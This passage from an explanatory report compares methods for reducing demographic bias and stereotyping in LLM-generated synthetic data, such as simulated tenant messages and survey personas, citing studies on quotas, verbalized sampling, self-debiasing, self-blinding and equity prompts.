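BAME did better on combinations of ethnicity and gender. With the simple request, Claude's most common combination had 1.8 times its target share on average, and its least common had 0.5 times. With BAME, these figures were 1.3 and 0.7. Llama improved similarly, but GPT-4 Turbo's most common combination still had 1.8 times its target. But the BAME prompt also asked for equal numbers of women and men within each ethnicity, which the simple request didn't. That difference could explain some or all of the improvement.

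Asking for all 24 stories at once probably helps because the model can take account of the characters it has already written, which it can't do across 100 separate requests. The disadvantage is that stories written in batches were only one to three sentences long, while single stories often ran to more than 800 words. The shorter length would matter less for rent messages.

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that prompts generally failed to bring gender, race and sentiment closer to a target distribution over repeated generations. In one model, an explicit instruction reduced the mismatch score for an even racial split from 0.319 to 0.240, but the gender results moved further from both an even split and real-world shares.

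Changing the shares may also leave stereotypes in place. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models write 75 stories about each of 106 occupations, without asking for balance. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. Yet in every model, the ranking of occupations from most male to most female matched human stereotypes better than the US workforce. The workforce figures often combine several occupations, which could account for part of the difference. But a model can raise the share of women without changing the ranking. If the share rises from 90% to 98% among nurses and from 15% to 60% among engineers, engineering is still the more male job.

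### Drawing attributes outside the model

Models are poor at making random choices, even when the prompt states the probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, with one choice per request. It chose A in all 200 requests. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B but still didn't produce the requested mix.

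Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52, which means that 52% of the choices would have to change to match the target. Adding sample choices to the prompt reduced the distance only to 0.50. Training models to follow instructions seems to increase the distance. On a similar set of tasks, it was 0.20 for the original Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for the version trained to follow instructions.

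Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Temperature divides the difference between two options' scores before the program picks one. On some tasks the leading option was 14 points ahead, so a 70/30 split would need a temperature *T* for which

e^(14/*T*) = 70/30.

The answer is about 17, and GPT-4o's limit is 2.

An ordinary program can do what the model can't. For 100 tenant messages, the office could:

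1. Write the target as a table of complete combinations, such as race with income.
2. Fill a fixed quota for each combination, or use a random-number generator.
3. Choose each tenant's problem in the same way, preferably from the office's records.
4. Send the model one tenant per prompt.
5. Count the results and read a sample.

Suppose 60% of Black tenants and 40% of white tenants have low incomes. The quotas would be:

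| | Low income | Higher income | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black tenants | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| White tenants | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

If the office chose race and income separately, it would expect about 14 low-income Black tenants instead of 18, and the link between race and income would disappear. That would suit a test of whether the system treats tenants of different races differently at the same income, but not a test on realistic mail. Quotas are also more exact in a small set than random draws, which would give the number of Black tenants a standard deviation of 4.6.

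Published studies handle these links in different ways. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) draws each persona's education from US Census tables for people of the same age, gender and race. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) draws a basic profile, including income, from census data and then has a model add detail. *VERA-MH* (2026), which simulates conversations about mental health, fixes the shares for suicide risk and assigns other characteristics independently. It leaves out race because the model might produce racial stereotypes.

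The same approach works for images. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, over 80% of the people generated from prompts such as "a smiling person" had one of the two lightest skin types on a six-type scale. When the researchers set an equal target for each skin type and wrote a separate prompt for each, every type came within 2% of its 16.7% target.

With this method, the program sets the number of Black tenants, but the model still generates what they write. All 30 could mention their heritage and resilience without changing the group shares. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, every prompt specified the person's group, yet the self-descriptions differed between groups in variety and in the number of stereotyped words. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that persona prompts often reduced a group's survey answers to a single stereotypical response.

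If the office chooses the tenant's problem instead of leaving it to the model, there is less room for stereotypes. The office could also leave race out of the prompt and add a name after the model has written the message, so the content can't depend on the tenant's group. This would work well for testing equal treatment, but it would miss any real differences in the problems that groups report.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

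A model that gives one typical answer at a time may give more varied answers when asked for several at once. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asks for five answers in one request, with a probability for each. A variant asks only for answers with a probability below 10%.

Part of their explanation is that people who rate answers during training prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, the raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. In their mathematical model, training on such ratings changes the probability *p* of equally good answers so that

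new probability ∝ *p*^*γ*, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

Here *α* is the strength of the preference for typical text, and *β* is how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If *γ* is 3, a 60/40 choice between two equally good openings becomes 77/23.

Asking for answers with their probabilities made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But more diverse answers aren't necessarily closer to the office's target. In a test with US states, the stated probabilities resembled how often each state appears in a sample of training text. For tenants, the method might therefore reproduce the racial mix of the training data instead of that of the people who write to the office. The office would also need to pick among the five answers according to their probabilities, because using all five would give them equal weight.

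Asking a model for a distribution is better suited to estimating totals than to simulating individual respondents. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe a distribution, it was off by 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it had to choose one option at a time. On 100 US opinion questions, asking once for the percentage giving each answer produced an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when 100 personas answered separately. For studies that need individual respondents, changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between requests reduced the personas' error by 21%.

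Asking models for probabilities can make their answers too varied. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared three models' answers with a Turkish survey. Asking for probabilities improved the match by 7 to 10 points out of 100, but the spread of answers went from about half that of real people to 26–37% above it. A statistical correction reduced the excess to 11% and improved the match by another two points.

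Özkan found little support for using the method to study differences between groups. In a test of whether the model responded to the prompt's content, an irrelevant change moved the average opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, while a relevant change moved it by 1.13. A difference between two groups' synthetic answers could therefore come from an irrelevant change in wording.

Asking for probabilities may not add much, either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking only for many answers worked about as well. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93% of the possible answers without probabilities and 87% with them. This test counted different correct answers, so it provides little evidence about whether the answers appear at realistic rates.

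### Asking the model to review its answer

In *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) tested two ways for a model to correct itself. In the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo explained which answers relied on invalid assumptions before choosing one. In the second, it answered, then was told to remove bias and answer again.

The researchers used 15,556 questions from BBQ, the bias test that Hida and colleagues used to compare prompt formats. They kept only the questions without enough information, so the right answer was always that nobody could tell. The bias score is

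(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype − 1).

A score of 0 is ideal, and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype. The score fell from 0.136 to 0.045 when the model gave an explanation before answering, and to 0.023 when it answered a second time. Answering again corrected 19.5% of all answers and made 4.5% worse.

A model could also improve its score by becoming more cautious. If 20% of its answers are wrong and 84% of those fit the stereotype, it scores 0.136. If it then says "can't be determined" more often and only 5% are wrong, the score falls to 0.034, even if 84% of the wrong answers still fit the stereotype. Without questions that have a clear answer, the study can't show whether the model became too cautious.

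For the rent messages, the office could ask the model to list every personal detail, delete those the request doesn't need and rewrite the message. This might catch an irrelevant mention of race, but Gallegos and colleagues tested this approach only on multiple-choice questions. Reviewing one message also can't show that 90 of the other 99 come from low-income tenants.

### Withholding the attribute instead of ignoring it

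In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters. They wrote eight versions of each decision, covering two genders and four racial groups, plus a blind version that mentioned neither gender nor race. They measured how far each answer was from the answer to the blind version.

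The distances in the table are in log-odds. A difference of 1.34 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79% or 21%.

| Prompt that includes race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only the redacted version that follows | 3.81 | 7.25 |

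Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers, but most reduced the average differences between groups. With the redacted version, those differences were no longer statistically significant. The instructions often made models more likely to answer "yes" to everyone, which would increase the distance from the blind answers without favouring any group. Group averages alone would therefore hide large changes to individual decisions.

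Sending the blind version to a fresh copy of the model was the method that worked. When Christian and Mazor gave the copy's answer to the original models, the models mostly followed it. The models' answers were closer to the blind ones than they were with no instruction, and the significant group differences disappeared.

The models didn't do this reliably themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen queried a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of those queries and GPT-4.1 in 33%. The office would do better to have a program remove the attribute, check the result and use the blind answer directly. It could also send the model versions of a message that differ only in race, and flag the message if its urgency rating changes.

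Withholding race removes its direct influence but leaves clues such as names, neighbourhoods and dialect. In Li, Zhang and Zhang's test on criminal-justice records, switching only the stated race changed too few decisions to explain the racial gap. Some requests also depend on a sensitive attribute. For example, a message asking for a wheelchair ramp makes little sense if it leaves out the disability.

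### An equity instruction that backfired

A well-meant instruction can lead a model to add the attributes that the office wants to keep out. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) gave 47 models 2,000 medical questions in four versions. One version had no extra sentence, and the others added an irrelevant instruction, a neutral clinical one, or one to consider diversity and equity.

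With the equity instruction, the proportion of responses that added demographic details missing from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%, with increases in all 47 models. The prompt's extra length can't explain this, because the rate stayed at 0.7% with the irrelevant instruction and was typically 18 times as high with the equity instruction as with the neutral one. Of the responses that added details, 61% mentioned race or ethnicity and 52% mentioned socioeconomic status.

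Most of the additions did no obvious harm. About 91% were general statements about a population, and 68% were accurate and left the answer unchanged. Some of these statements arguably followed the instruction to consider disparities. Only 0.71% of all responses to the equity prompt attached an invented attribute to the patient.

According to the models that scored the responses, the added details changed the answer in 2.4% of responses, nearly always to a wrong one. In one case, a 40-year-old woman had a painless neck swelling and signs of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis with the other three versions. With the equity instruction, it discussed rates among Black and Hispanic women and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis instead. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2.4 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%, possibly because some of the changed answers would have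 been wrong anyway or because the instruction improved others.

Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the equity instruction, which suggests that the office should name the behaviour it wants. "Treat tenants equitably" could lead a model to discuss race, while the office can check whether a model has followed "Mention only the details supplied below". Mardian and Liu didn't test such an instruction, so the office would need to compare it with a prompt that has no fairness instruction.

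### Making survey answers less socially desirable

Synthetic respondents can also be unbalanced in what they say. Models often choose the answer that sounds most acceptable, which can hide real disagreement. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, compared three models with 5,441 respondents to a US election survey. They tested four changes to the prompts:

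- Neutral wording in the third person, such as "How would this respondent assess" the policy.
- Reversed questions, so that agreement meant the opposite.
- An instruction to value logic and objectivity.
- A request for honest answers, with a promise not to judge them.

The table shows how each change affected the average gap between the models' answers and people's, on a scale from the least to the most socially desirable answer. Negative numbers mean the models' answers moved closer to people's.

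| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral third-person wording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed questions | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to be logical | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Request for honesty | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

The third-person wording helped two of the three models. The distances before any change were 0.314 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.198 for GPT-4.1-mini, so most of the error remained. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to be logical and asking it to be honest each made its results worse, by more than differences between questions would easily explain. Reversing a question sometimes changed its meaning, which could account for some of the poor results.

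The study used nine questions for this measure, or six for the reversed versions, and ran each condition once. The socially desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on every question, so the measure can't fully separate a preference for socially desirable answers from political bias. If the office surveys synthetic tenants, "How would this tenant rate repairs?" is worth testing against "How do you rate repairs?", but the better wording may depend on the model.

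### Which failures each method addresses

Zero-shot prompts contain no examples for a model to copy, so the methods differ mainly in how they affect exaggeration and irrelevant mentions of sensitive attributes. If the office kept its examples and chose the attributes outside the model, the model would no longer copy each group's share of the examples, but it could still copy their wording.

| Method | Irrelevant mentions | Exaggerated group shares | Exaggerated influence or stereotypes |
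|---|---|---|---|
| Request for equal shares | May increase them by bringing up ethnicity | Helps in batches, but unevenly across models | Can leave stereotypes unchanged |
| Attributes chosen outside the model | May increase them if the prompt states race | Fixes the shares of the chosen attributes | Doesn't fix the content |
| Several answers with probabilities | Untested | Reduces repetition but may miss the target | Weak evidence on differences between groups |
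| Review and rewrite | Might remove them, but untested | Can't detect them from one output | Reduced stereotyped answers in multiple-choice questions |
| Attribute withheld | Makes them less likely | Doesn't control them | Removes direct influence, but clues remain |
| Third-person survey questions | Untested | Doesn't address them | Reduced socially desirable answers in two of three models, but not tested on group stereotypes |
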